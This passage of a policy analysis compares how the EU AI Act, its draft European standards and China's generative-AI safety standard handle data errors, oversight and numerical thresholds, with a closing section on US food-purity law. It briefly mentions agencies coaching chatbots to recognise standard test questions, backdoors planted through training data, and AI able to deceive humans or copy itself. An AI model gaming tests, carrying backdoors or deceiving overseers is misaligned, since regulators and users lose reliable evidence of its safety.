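There is good evidence that "free of errors" was a drafting mistake. The Commission told governments that it did not mean the phrase literally, and its own recital was softer. No provider could have shown that it complied, for the statistical reasons given above. The legislators softened the duty on errors, but they added duties on bias and kept "complete" and "correct" for instructions, where providers can come close to meeting them. They also relied on testing, not just the data, to protect people. In the proposal, the January 2022 draft and the final text, Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and appropriate to the intended purpose, although the provider picks the thresholds.

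Under the literal wording, an authority could have won its case with a single wrong label. Now an authority that finds 40,000 wrong labels in a million has to show that the provider could have had fewer. To do that, it needs to know what other data existed, what checking would have cost and what error rates competitors achieve. If the provider has followed a harmonised standard that covers the point, the presumption of conformity makes the case even harder to prove.

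Some of the recorded reasons concern burden rather than impossibility. Sweden called the original formulation "too strict", Belgium wanted something "practically implementable", and the presidency worried about "excessive" oversight requirements. A government may also call a duty impossible when its companies just find it expensive. These comments were opening positions in a negotiation, so they warrant some caution.

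The case for removing the literal requirement of zero errors is convincing, but it does not explain the choice of replacement. Governments had proposed several attainable wordings, including one from Denmark that would have set a minimum based on the system's purpose. The legislators chose a phrase that sets no clear minimum. It also fails to resolve Denmark's other complaint, that providers, especially small companies, could not tell when they had complied. In Article 14, impossibility is a good reason to delete "fully", but it does little to justify changing the detection of anomalies from a required result to an aim, because people can detect anomalies and a trial can measure how well they do it.

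How much protection was lost depends on how people apply the words, so it can't be determined from the drafting papers. A court could decide that "the best extent possible" requires two radiologists for every X-ray, or it could accept an ordinary data-cleaning routine. The first reading might protect patients better than an absolute ban that authorities were unwilling to enforce. No authority has had to choose yet, since the high-risk rules don't apply before December 2027.

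### What the 2026 amendment changed

When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it kept both phrases, leaving Article 14 and the sentence about errors in Article 10(3) unchanged. The main change to Article 10 concerns sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin or health. Providers of high-risk systems could already use such data, under strict conditions, to find and correct bias. The amendment moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to providers of other AI systems and to organisations that use AI. This could help address errors concentrated in one group, because comparing results across ethnic groups requires knowing who belongs to which.

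The amendment also softened a related duty in Article 4, which had required companies to ensure that their staff were sufficiently "AI literate", meaning that they knew enough to use AI sensibly. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". In the recital, the legislators cite the "additional compliance burden", particularly for smaller enterprises, and the view that strict obligations would not suit every company. They did not argue that the old duty was impossible. It is hard to dispute that this rewording eases the pressure on companies. That matters for oversight, because how well a person understands a system depends partly on what they knew beforehand.

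The amendment also requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where it will limit the application of Articles 9 to 15, among others, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It may do so only where the product's own safety law gives equivalent or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. Most of the Act, including Articles 10 and 14, no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission has to add requirements that reflect the Act's to the EU's separate law on machinery, so its officials will have to decide again how to phrase the duties on data errors and on overseers' understanding.

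The amendment also postponed the rules for high-risk AI, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They wrote that keeping the original timetable risked a significant rise in costs.

A system already on the market on the relevant date does not have to comply unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so one unit sold in time is enough. If a company sells the first unit of an X-ray system in July 2028, it can keep selling that model unchanged for years without meeting Article 10(3). Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

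## What the European AI standards require

JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee that writes the standards for the AI Act, has existed since June 2021. According to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the committee had published 18 documents by July 2026 and was working on 35 more. Its standards most relevant to data errors and human oversight are EN 18286 on quality management and four drafts, marked "prEN": prEN 18284 on data sets, prEN 18283 on bias, prEN 18228 on risk management and prEN 18229-3 on human oversight.

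The material JTC 21 has made public about these five documents sets no maximum share of wrong labels and no minimum level of understanding for an overseer. The texts on risk and quality management leave such targets to the provider. The drafts on data, bias and oversight might contain limits, but the public can see only abstracts, outlines and a table of contents.

### What the Commission asked for

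The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the 2023 request because the final Act differed from the proposal and the work was late. The new request gave CEN and CENELEC ten weeks, until 31 August 2025.

On data, the Commission asked only for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 10", and it used the same wording for human oversight and Article 14. It therefore left JTC 21 to interpret "to the best extent possible" in Article 10 and "properly understand" in Article 14. An earlier passage of the request refers to specific requirements in the section on human oversight, but that section contains none. The reference may be left over from an older version.

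The Commission was more demanding about accuracy, by which it meant how well the finished system performs its task, not the accuracy of its data. Standards have to ensure "an appropriate level of accuracy". Where justified, they also have to provide metrics for measuring particular kinds of system against "suitably defined levels", which is the closest the Commission came to asking for numbers.

The general rules of the request give JTC 21 a lot of freedom. Standards must contain "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable". Specifications may be "process-based", which allows the committee to turn a requirement to achieve a result into a requirement to follow a process. Because AI systems have such different purposes, a standard may also offer several technical options for the provider to choose from.

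The Commission also defined "state of the art" as what the field accepts as good practice, which need not include the latest research. Providers must take the state of the art into account when they apply Article 10. Under this definition, a provider probably wouldn't have to use a new tool for finding label errors until most of its competitors did.

### From draft to citation

A working group of experts from the national standards bodies writes the draft. The draft then goes to public enquiry, in which the standards bodies of 34 countries collect comments and vote. Seven of those countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, are outside the EU. The working group revises the text, the national bodies normally hold a second, formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard. Every member must then adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

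The European Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials had registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. About a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. They mainly found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope.

For the final assessment, the Commission will use a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under this checklist, a standard's wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits the last criterion badly, since its enquiry draft has whole clauses on the provider's resources and competence. But the committee could hardly avoid them, because the Act requires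 a quality management system.

A member state or the European Parliament can still object formally to a standard after it has been cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Before citation, the five standards had reached very different stages, and the public could read very different amounts of them:

| Standard | Subject | Latest known stage | What is public |
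|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, cited in October 2026 | Full enquiry draft of October 2025 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Contents and opening pages |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Enquiry, until 7 October 2026 in Germany | Table of contents |
| prEN 18284 | Data sets | In development | Abstract and a 2025 outline |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development | A 2025 outline |

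The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European trade union confederation (ETUC) reported that the drafters had finished the risk draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry. The German enquiry dates for human oversight come from *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry by Germany's standards body, DIN, which sells the full draft from €105.20. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a start date of September 2024 for the data standard and lists no draft.

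EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry to citation. At that pace, a data standard that entered enquiry in January 2027 would be cited around the time the high-risk rules start to apply. The Commission's request, as issued, expires before then, on 28 February 2027.

### Measuring correctness

According to the abstract of prEN 18284 in StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the standard will provide metrics for "representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness". These would fill a gap in the Act, but a testable criterion also needs a threshold for what counts as acceptable.

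In June 2025, James Davenport of the University of Bath, who convenes the JTC 21 working group responsible for data, listed the draft's chapters in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. The chapters follow a data set from planning and raw data through labelling, release and maintenance to retirement. A final chapter covers use in AI, especially the "semantic independence" of testing data. This presumably means that test items shouldn't be near-copies of training items, as when two X-rays of the same patient are taken a day apart. Most of the headings concern governance and methodology, which suggests process duties.

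The committee has existing measures to draw on. ISO/IEC 5259-2 is an international standard of 2024 on data quality for machine learning, and CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes its scope as a quality model, measures and guidance on reporting. A JTC 21 technical report, CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), relates standards of this kind to EU rules. Most of the measures are ratios. In simplified form:

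- accuracy = correct values / values checked
- completeness = values present / values expected
- representativeness = relevant attributes found in the data / relevant attributes in the target population

Suppose a hospital has ten X-rays, each of which should have three values recorded: the patient's age group, sex and the label. One X-ray is missing its age group and another is missing its label. Radiologists re-read the images and find that one of the nine labels is wrong and everything else is right. The hospital's patients fall into five age groups, and the collection includes four of them.

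| What the provider counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Values present | 28 / 30 | 93% |
| X-rays with no missing value | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Correct values, among all recorded values | 27 / 28 | 96% |
| Correct labels, among recorded labels | 8 / 9 | 89% |
| Correct labels, among all X-rays | 8 / 10 | 80% |
| Age groups covered | 4 / 5 | 80% |

The provider could truthfully report that the same ten X-rays are 96% or 80% correct. The higher figure includes ages and sexes, which are easy to record, so it gives less weight to mistakes in the labels, which the system learns from to recognise pneumonia. A standard that specified which entries to count would stop providers from choosing the most flattering figure, even if it did nothing else.

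The representativeness ratio has a worse weakness, because adding a single X-ray of a patient from the missing age group would raise it to 100%, even though one image is not enough to train or test a system for that group. Detecting this problem would require comparing each group's share of the data with its share of the hospital's patients, or setting a minimum number of images per group.

Every accuracy figure also depends on the people checking the labels, who may make the same mistakes as the labellers. The data standard therefore needs formulas and also rules for who re-checks the labels and how many labels they re-check.

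### Who sets the pass mark

The most explicit draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to establish objective criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The quoted sentence comes almost word for word from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices.

The approach is well established in medical devices, where an independent body reviews the manufacturer's file for many products. Most providers of systems for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act will instead assess their own systems. The draft also covers risks to fundamental rights, and one of its annexes deals with setting criteria for acceptable interference with those rights. A manufacturer can compare the injury rate of a new infusion pump with that of older pumps, but a provider of recruitment software has much less basis for deciding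 how much unequal treatment of applicants is acceptable.

The draft does limit how providers choose their criteria. One clause covers the process for setting and updating the criteria, another covers the overall remaining risk, and an annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria. An assessor could reject a criterion that a provider had made up. But if the reasoning were documented and plausible, the assessor would have no figure in the standard to show that the result was too lenient.

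EN 18286 takes a similar approach, at least in its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025). The draft defines a quality objective as a "measurable goal" that the provider sets for itself, and quality as compliance with the regulatory requirements, including those of the Act. This makes the definition circular for data errors, since the only limit it gives on wrong labels is Article 10's requirement to have as few as possible. The clause on data management takes up less than a page of the draft, so any detail will have to come from prEN 18284.

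The draft on human oversight is fairly concrete, judging by DIN's table of contents. Its clauses cover how quickly a person has to react, what to do when a system acts too fast for anyone to intervene, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing the system's output. An engineer can check whether these functions exist and work. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

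The draft has headings on help with interpreting outputs and on training material for overseers, but no heading mentions understanding. If the clauses match their headings, an assessor might confirm that a hospital's staff received a manual and an explanation tool without finding out whether they could tell when the X-ray system was likely to be wrong. A test for automation bias would partly show whether they could, provided the draft specifies what counts as failing.

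### "Strictly necessary"

JTC 21 decided not to standardise at least one provision, Article 10(5). Until the 2026 amendment, it let providers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias where this was "strictly necessary" and where other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job. Davenport explained that the provision was left out because it was a conditional permission rather than a requirement, and because the committee lacked both precedents and specific knowledge. In the slides, Davenport asked in particular how to standardise "cannot be effectively fulfilled" and "strictly necessary", and said that help would be welcome.

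Both phrases are absolutes. To show that other data cannot reveal a bias, a provider would have to rule out every synthetic data set that anyone could make, including those nobody has tried. Statistical testing can't establish that, for the same reason that a sample without errors can't establish that there are none overall.

A committee could still turn the condition into a required procedure. A provider might have to try two or three named alternatives, measure how much of a known bias each one detects, and use sensitive data only if all of them fall short by a stated margin. Compliance would be checkable, but a provider that wanted to use the sensitive data would have little reason to make the alternatives work well.

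Leaving the permission out was also hard to reconcile with the Commission's request, issued four days before Davenport's talk, to cover "all elements" of Article 10. The amendment removed that conflict by moving the permission out of Article 10, but more companies now have to interpret the permission's conditions without a standard.

The bias draft had a more basic gap at the time. With the deadline nine weeks away, its outline included a section called "Measures of bias", beside which Davenport had written "help welcomed". This request from a volunteer committee suggests that at least some criteria were missing because the experts didn't yet have them, and that companies' resistance to strict limits wasn't the whole explanation.

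### Whether standards should contain numbers

People who want numerical thresholds in the standards argue that almost anything complies without them. Suppose one provider sets a target of 90% correct labels and achieves 92%, while a competitor sets a target of 99% and achieves 98.5%. The first provider meets its target even though 8% of its labels are wrong, while the second misses with only 1.5% wrong. This gives providers a reason to set lower targets. If the standard is cited, the presumption of conformity would also cover the data set with 92% correct labels.

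The standards bodies have raised expectations of something firmer than a target that each provider picks for itself. In The European Files, they said that standards help convert abstract legislation into "measurable criteria". A self-chosen target is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist, which bans arbitrary choices.

Opponents of fixed numbers reply that high-risk systems differ too much for one number to suit them all. The Act covers exam marking, border control and medical devices, and an error rate that hardly matters in one could be dangerous in another. Even within one system, a single percentage would treat different mistakes as equally bad. Labelling a healthy patient's X-ray "pneumonia" may lead to an unnecessary follow-up scan, while missing a real case may delay treatment.

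They also point out that fixed numerical limits become outdated. JTC 21 needed five years to produce its first standard for the Act, so it could not quickly tighten a limit when better tools for finding label errors appeared.

Numerical targets can also distort the work of preparing data. The easiest way to raise the share of correct labels is to delete the images on which radiologists disagree. The remaining data would be cleaner but lack the difficult cases, where a hospital most needs the system to be reliable.

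These objections are convincing against a single figure for all high-risk AI, but much weaker against figures for particular uses, which the Commission's request allows. A standard for chest X-ray systems could set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, and forbid dropping disputed images. Writing a standard for each use would take a lot of work, and the committee is already late with the general standards.

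A standard could also take a middle course and specify how providers must derive the limit on data errors. A provider could add known errors to its labels, retrain the system and record how far its performance falls. It would then have to set its limit below the error rate at which the system breached the provider's risk criteria. Different uses would get different limits, and an outsider could repeat the experiment. The provider would still control the risk criteria, but it could no longer pick a limit unrelated to harm.

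Even without setting a limit, a standard could require providers to publish the measured error rate, its denominator and the number of items checked. Hospitals could then compare products, and authorities would learn what error rates careful providers achieve.

### Who decides

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI standards work. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and ensure a better balance of interests.

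The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of JTC 21's experts, according to a questionnaire launched in March 2025. It added that industry's central role was reasonable because the work needs technical expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, convenes the working group on risk, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

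The headcount is weak evidence against the complaint. Outsiders can't check the figure, because the Commission holds no official statistics on the experts' interests and the membership list doesn't show their employers. "Independents" might include consultants with corporate clients, which is what the complainant wanted disclosed. A large company can also pay someone to attend every meeting for years, whereas the trade unions' confederation receives on average €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, of which AI is only a part. This doesn't show that industry got its way on thresholds, but nobody outside the committee can find out whether it did.

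The dispute intensified in October 2025, when the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. They let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups. They also allowed a standard that passed its enquiry vote to be published without the formal vote.

The objections are that a small group is easier to dominate and that national bodies need the formal vote to reject a text if the drafters have ignored their comments. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures responded to serious delays and left the working groups and the public enquiry in place. The shortcut seems to have made little difference to EN 18286, since CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. It could matter more for the data standard, which is further behind and involves more contentious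 choices.

The European Ombudsman spent 14 months on the complaint. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee but pressed it on the secrecy of agendas, minutes and membership. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that the public interest justified disclosing finished harmonised standards, but Anjinho noted that it had not decided whether the same applied to the papers produced in drafting them.

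The Commission opposed releasing the preparatory papers. It argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, that release would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The last point is only partly reassuring, because a commenter can object to a missing threshold but can't find out who proposed leaving it out, or why.

*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) is the decision of 25 November in which Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it subjected their standards to "meaningful substantive review". But she suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness, and the European Ombudsman published the request two days later.

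Her confidence in the review is reasonable for most of a standard's content, such as whether it covers every paragraph of Article 10, but less so for thresholds. The Commission told her that it cannot interfere with technical content as long as a standard meets the legal requirements, and the Act gives no error rate that officials could compare with the one in a standard. If JTC 21 lets providers choose the figure, the Commission could object that the criterion is too vague to verify, but it would have no legal figure to replace it with.

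## What China's numerical standard requires

China's standard for generative AI sets numerical thresholds, which the public European texts lack. GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. It excludes any source of training data in which more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", and it requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks. The English translation is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

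The preface names the people and organisations that drafted the standard, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Outsiders can see which companies took part, which they can't do for JTC 21. But they can't see who proposed 5%, and the standard gives no reason for any of its figures.

### Rules for training data

A provider must check each data source twice. A source can be a website's domain name, a data supplier or an open-source data set. Before collecting, the provider assesses a random sample, and if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. It then samples what it has collected and applies the same limit before training. "Illegal and unhealthy" covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks, including inciting people to subvert the state, age discrimination and invasion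 of privacy. The provider can use human checkers, keyword searches or classification models, which are AI systems that sort content into categories.

The standard has separate rules for labels, which it calls annotations. "Functional" annotation teaches a model to do tasks, such as summarising a report. People must check a sample from every batch. If they find inaccurate content, the provider must have the batch annotated again, and if they find illegal or unhealthy content, it must discard the batch. "Safety" annotation teaches a model to respond safely. Every item must be approved by at least one auditor who did not annotate it.

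The rule for functional annotation amounts to acceptance sampling with no errors allowed, but the standard doesn't set a sample size. If 5% of a batch is wrong, a sample of 100 will almost always include an error, while a sample of ten will include none 60% of the time. A provider that wants to avoid redoing batches therefore has a reason to use small samples.

### Sample sizes and pass marks

Appendix B of the standard, marked "for reference", describes how to assess compliance. Its main numerical tests are these:

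| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% free of listed risks |
| Model outputs, checked by people | 1,000 test questions | 90% free of listed risks |
| Model outputs, checked by software | 1,000 test questions | 90% free of listed risks |
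| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test is a sensible addition because a model that refused every question would produce no harmful content and pass the three tests above it, but would be useless. The questions a model must answer cover subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity, gender and health, which a nervous provider might otherwise block entirely.

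The software check of training data may be easier to pass than the manual one, although it looks stricter. Providers have to filter all their data before training, and the appendix describes classification models as tools for both filtering data and assessing outputs. The standard doesn't require a different tool for the check, so a provider could filter its data with a classification model and then check the result with the same model, which would miss whatever it missed the first time.

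### The chance that a bad source passes

Appendix B tells the assessor to pick at least 10% of the provider's records of source checks and verify the share of bad content in each, but it gives no sample size for checking a single source. The 4,000 items are for testing all the training data of one type, so the provider decides how many items to sample from each website or supplier.

Suppose 7% of a source's content is bad. In a sample of 100, the source passes if the checkers find five bad items or fewer. Adding up the binomial probabilities for zero to five bad items, as in the NIST example, gives a 29% chance of passing. If the provider chose to sample 4,000 items, the source would pass with 200 bad items or fewer, and its chance of passing would fall to about one in eight million.

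| True share of bad content | Chance of passing, sample of 100 | Chance of passing, sample of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 79% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 62% | 52% |
| 6% | 44% | 0.4% |
| 7% | 29% | 1 in 8 million |
| 10% | 6% | Effectively none |

These figures assume that the checkers recognise every bad item. Two independent samples of 100, one before collection and one after, would reduce the chance of passing to about 8% for the source with 7% bad content. But the standard doesn't forbid providers from drawing another sample after a failure, and with up to three draws at a single check, that source would pass 64% of the time. The small sample also wrongly rejects a source with 4% bad content about a fifth of the time.

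The later test of 4,000 items would probably not catch the bad source either. If the source supplied a tenth of the text and 1% of the remaining text was bad, 1.6% of all the text would be bad, well below the 4% that the manual check allows.

### What a 90% pass rate means

How often a chatbot gives harmful answers in use depends on how often people ask it questions like those in the test, as well as on its score. The test questions come from a bank of at least 2,000 that the provider builds around the 31 risks, while most people ask about recipes, homework or computer code, so a score of 90% does not mean that one user in ten gets a harmful answer. Suppose a chatbot with that score answers a million questions a day, and one in 1,000 of them resembles the test questions. If it fails on 10% of those, it gives 100 harmful answers a day, or 0.01% of the total. If users who enjoy provoking the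 chatbot raise the share of such questions to 5%, the number rises to 5,000.

The 90% also applies to what the model produces before any further processing. A provider may run a separate filter that blocks bad answers before users see them, so the service can be safer than its model. But the test doesn't cover harms outside the 31 categories.

Sampling error is a minor problem, because a model that fails 12% of such questions would pass a test of 1,000 only about 3% of the time. The choice of questions matters much more. The appendix requires at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks involving "socialist core values" or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the others. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so a provider with a bank of 2,000 questions can choose the subjects of the other 870. The provider also decides how hard the questions are, so one company's score of 97% may not be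 better than another's 92%.

TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, describes agencies that help companies train their chatbots to pass the test. The evidence is thin, but such agencies are a predictable result of a published pass mark. Their coaching could make a model safer in general, or just teach it to recognise the usual questions.

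### Percentages for content, effort for accuracy

The standard sets no required percentage for accuracy. Providers must use "technical measures" to make outputs conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception" and to reduce errors. Under Appendix B, the assessor looks for these measures in the provider's technical documents. A chatbot that answered 30% of ordinary factual questions wrongly could comply if its provider had documented a method for improving accuracy.

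The standard began as a draft technical document of October 2023, under which outputs "shall not contain erroneous content" (translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, 2023). No provider could have met that requirement. By February 2024 the drafters had replaced it with a duty to take technical measures, much as the regulators had softened the duty on training data in the 2023 measures.

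The 31 risks include content that is "grossly inconsistent" with scientific knowledge or mainstream perception, but only for sensitive services such as medical information and psychological counselling. Even for these services, the question bank must include at least 20 questions on that risk, so a medical chatbot tested on a bank of 2,000 could fail all 20 and its score would drop by one percentage point.

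Testers can mark answers to factual questions against a key, which is easier than judging whether an answer harms "the national image", one of the listed risks. One figure for 31 different risks is also just as uninformative as one accuracy figure for every subject would be. Difficulty of measurement therefore doesn't explain the difference, and the drafters' choice not to set a tolerance for factual errors suggests that controlling content was the higher priority.

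### Changes since 2024

The 2024 technical document, TC260-003, had almost the same sample sizes and pass marks as the 2025 standard, but it made them requirements in the main text (CSET, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2024). The 2025 standard keeps the 5% and 90% limits in its main text and moves the other figures to the reference appendix.

The older document required providers to "thoroughly filter out all" illegal and unhealthy information, but training data passed if 96% of a sample was clean. The 2025 text still requires providers to filter all the data but no longer requires them to remove all such information, which makes the wording consistent with the pass mark.

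Some rules became stricter. Providers used to take one manual sample of 4,000 from all their training data. The appendix now calls for 4,000 of each type, so a system trained on text, images, audio and video needs 16,000. The old document allowed an overall verdict of "partially met", with an explanation of how the provider planned to meet the rest. The new appendix allows only "compliant" or "non-compliant" for each item. Providers must also inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker can plant through the training data.

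The new standard weakens or drops other rules from the 2024 document. It no longer requires providers to give annotators "adequate and reasonable time" for each task, which was a simple protection against label errors. It also drops the instruction for providers to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive humans or copy itself, and for the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

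The limits haven't tightened, although models have improved greatly since they were set. The 5% limit dates from the October 2023 draft, and the 90% pass mark from the 2024 document at the latest. The test can still become harder, because the appendix calls for new questions at least monthly and new keywords at least weekly, but this depends on how hard the provider looks for difficult ones.

### Disagreement about what counts as safety

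Whether the standard keeps its safety purpose depends on what "safety" covers, and the Chinese word in its title, *anquan*, means both safety and security. The first group of risks includes violence, pornography and the promotion of terrorism, but also inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. A chatbot that gave an accurate account of a government abuse could therefore fail a test question. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that officials were testing models on political topics and that China's most popular chatbots declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

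The translators' introduction to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) describes the May 2024 draft as focused mainly on content "the Communist Party finds objectionable", including hate speech and copyright infringement as well as criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) is more favourable and treats the numerical thresholds as a sign that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based AI safety standards".

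The tests only weakly support that more favourable reading. They measure what a model says in reply to set questions, whereas a capability test would measure whether it can, for example, help a novice make a weapon. Weapons and malware are not among the 31 listed risks, although "endangering national security" might cover them. Still, the list contains many protections that people elsewhere would recognise, including those against discrimination, defamation and misuse of personal information. A single score of 90% combines these protections with political control, so a higher score could mean that a chatbot insults fewer people or that it avoids more historical topics.

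### Filing and enforcement

The "T" in GB/T marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that in practice the standard is the benchmark for the filing a public generative AI service needs before launch. For the filing, companies submit a safety self-assessment, their annotation rules, a list of blocked keywords and their test questions.

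Regulators test the model as well as reading the paperwork. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written under the pseudonym Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the process based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. Companies gave the provincial authorities test accounts, and officials or their contractors tried the model before launch. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the company adjusted the model and the testers tried it again, sometimes over several rounds.

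Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that many companies only had to register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan found that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan on public chatbots. They also suggest that the regulator's own tests, which it doesn't publish, may matter more than the provider's score.

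By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 applications built on filed models had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, as MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported. Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026, so the new standard has not stopped companies from launching services. Models may have improved, or the tests may be easy. There is no failure rate to help decide between these explanations, because regulators publish only the successes and a company that falls short can keep trying.

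The published penalties are mostly for skipped procedures. Two of the ten cases in Xinhua's *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026) involved AI services that had not carried out the required safety assessment. One had also failed to label AI-generated content, and regulators took it offline. They gave the operator of the other a warning. Neither case involved a source above 5% or a score below 90%.

A wider campaign that began in April 2026 targeted unfiled models, weak content filters and deliberately corrupted training data. In its first phase, authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed nine open-source data sets, according to National Business Daily's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Regulators in Zhejiang province also ordered improvements after reviewing the safety of training data. The announcement doesn't report how much bad content any of the data sets contained.

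Testing whether the limits make chatbots safer would require asking services the same questions before and after the standard took effect, and asking them of comparable services that it doesn't cover. Pi and colleagues also doubt that authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions, and the public sees only brief summaries in downloadable Word files.

CSET's translators say in their 2026 introduction that it is "unclear" how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China's AI industry. Frequent new versions are a particular problem for a system that relies on approval before launch, because the model officials tested may soon be out of date. The standard requires providers to repeat their own assessment after "important" updates, but it doesn't define "important".

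## How food law handled demands for purity

US law treats food as adulterated, and allows the government to seize it, if it consists even partly of a "filthy, putrid, or decomposed substance". Similar wording has been in force since 1906. Over the following century, Congress added equally strict rules on substances that cause cancer. American food law therefore shows what happened when regulators enforced an absolute requirement literally, relaxed it with a tolerance, or used a test to define what counted as zero.

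### What courts made of "any filthy substance"

The sentence on filth continues "or if it is otherwise unfit for food". Food companies argued that the word "otherwise" limited the ban to filth that made food unfit to eat. By the time of *United States v. Cases Containing Tomato Paste* (1954), several appeals courts had rejected that argument and read the ban literally, so it covered filthy food even if it was still fit to eat.

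Two years later another appeals court applied it to about 10,370 cases of tomato paste from a cannery in Utah. In *United States v. Cases More or Less Tomato Paste*, Swaim (1956) wrote for the court that strict enforcement "would ban all processed food from interstate commerce", because a scientist with a microscope could find some rot or filth in almost any can. Congress had told officials to set tolerances for unavoidable traces of poison. The judges thought Congress would have done the same for harmless traces of filth if anyone had raised the matter.

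They therefore adopted a limit that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had developed with the canning industry. Under the Howard mould count, an analyst looks at many small areas of a sample through a microscope and records the percentage that contain mould. Mould shows that rotten tomatoes went into the paste, even though nobody can see the rot after pulping. The FDA's limit was 40%. The method was crude, since tomatoes can rot without mould and repeated counts vary, and Swaim called the limit "somewhat arbitrary". The court still applied it strictly. When the company objected that a second count might be lower, Swaim replied that it might equally be higher. Paste canned in October averaged more than 40% and was unlawful, while September's paste was below 40% and went back to the company.

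The government did worse where it had no numerical limit to apply. A chemist testified that a single corn earworm could leave 150 to 200 fragments in the paste, and the highest count in the tests was six, so the court ignored the worm fragments. The government also lost its charge that conditions at the cannery were insanitary, which it supported with photographs of rubbish and pools of water at a labour camp about 150 feet away. Swaim admitted that without detailed rules judges tend to compare a factory with "the average condition of canneries". An authority enforcing the AI Act's "best extent possible" requirement could have the same difficulty if it has no benchmark for label errors.

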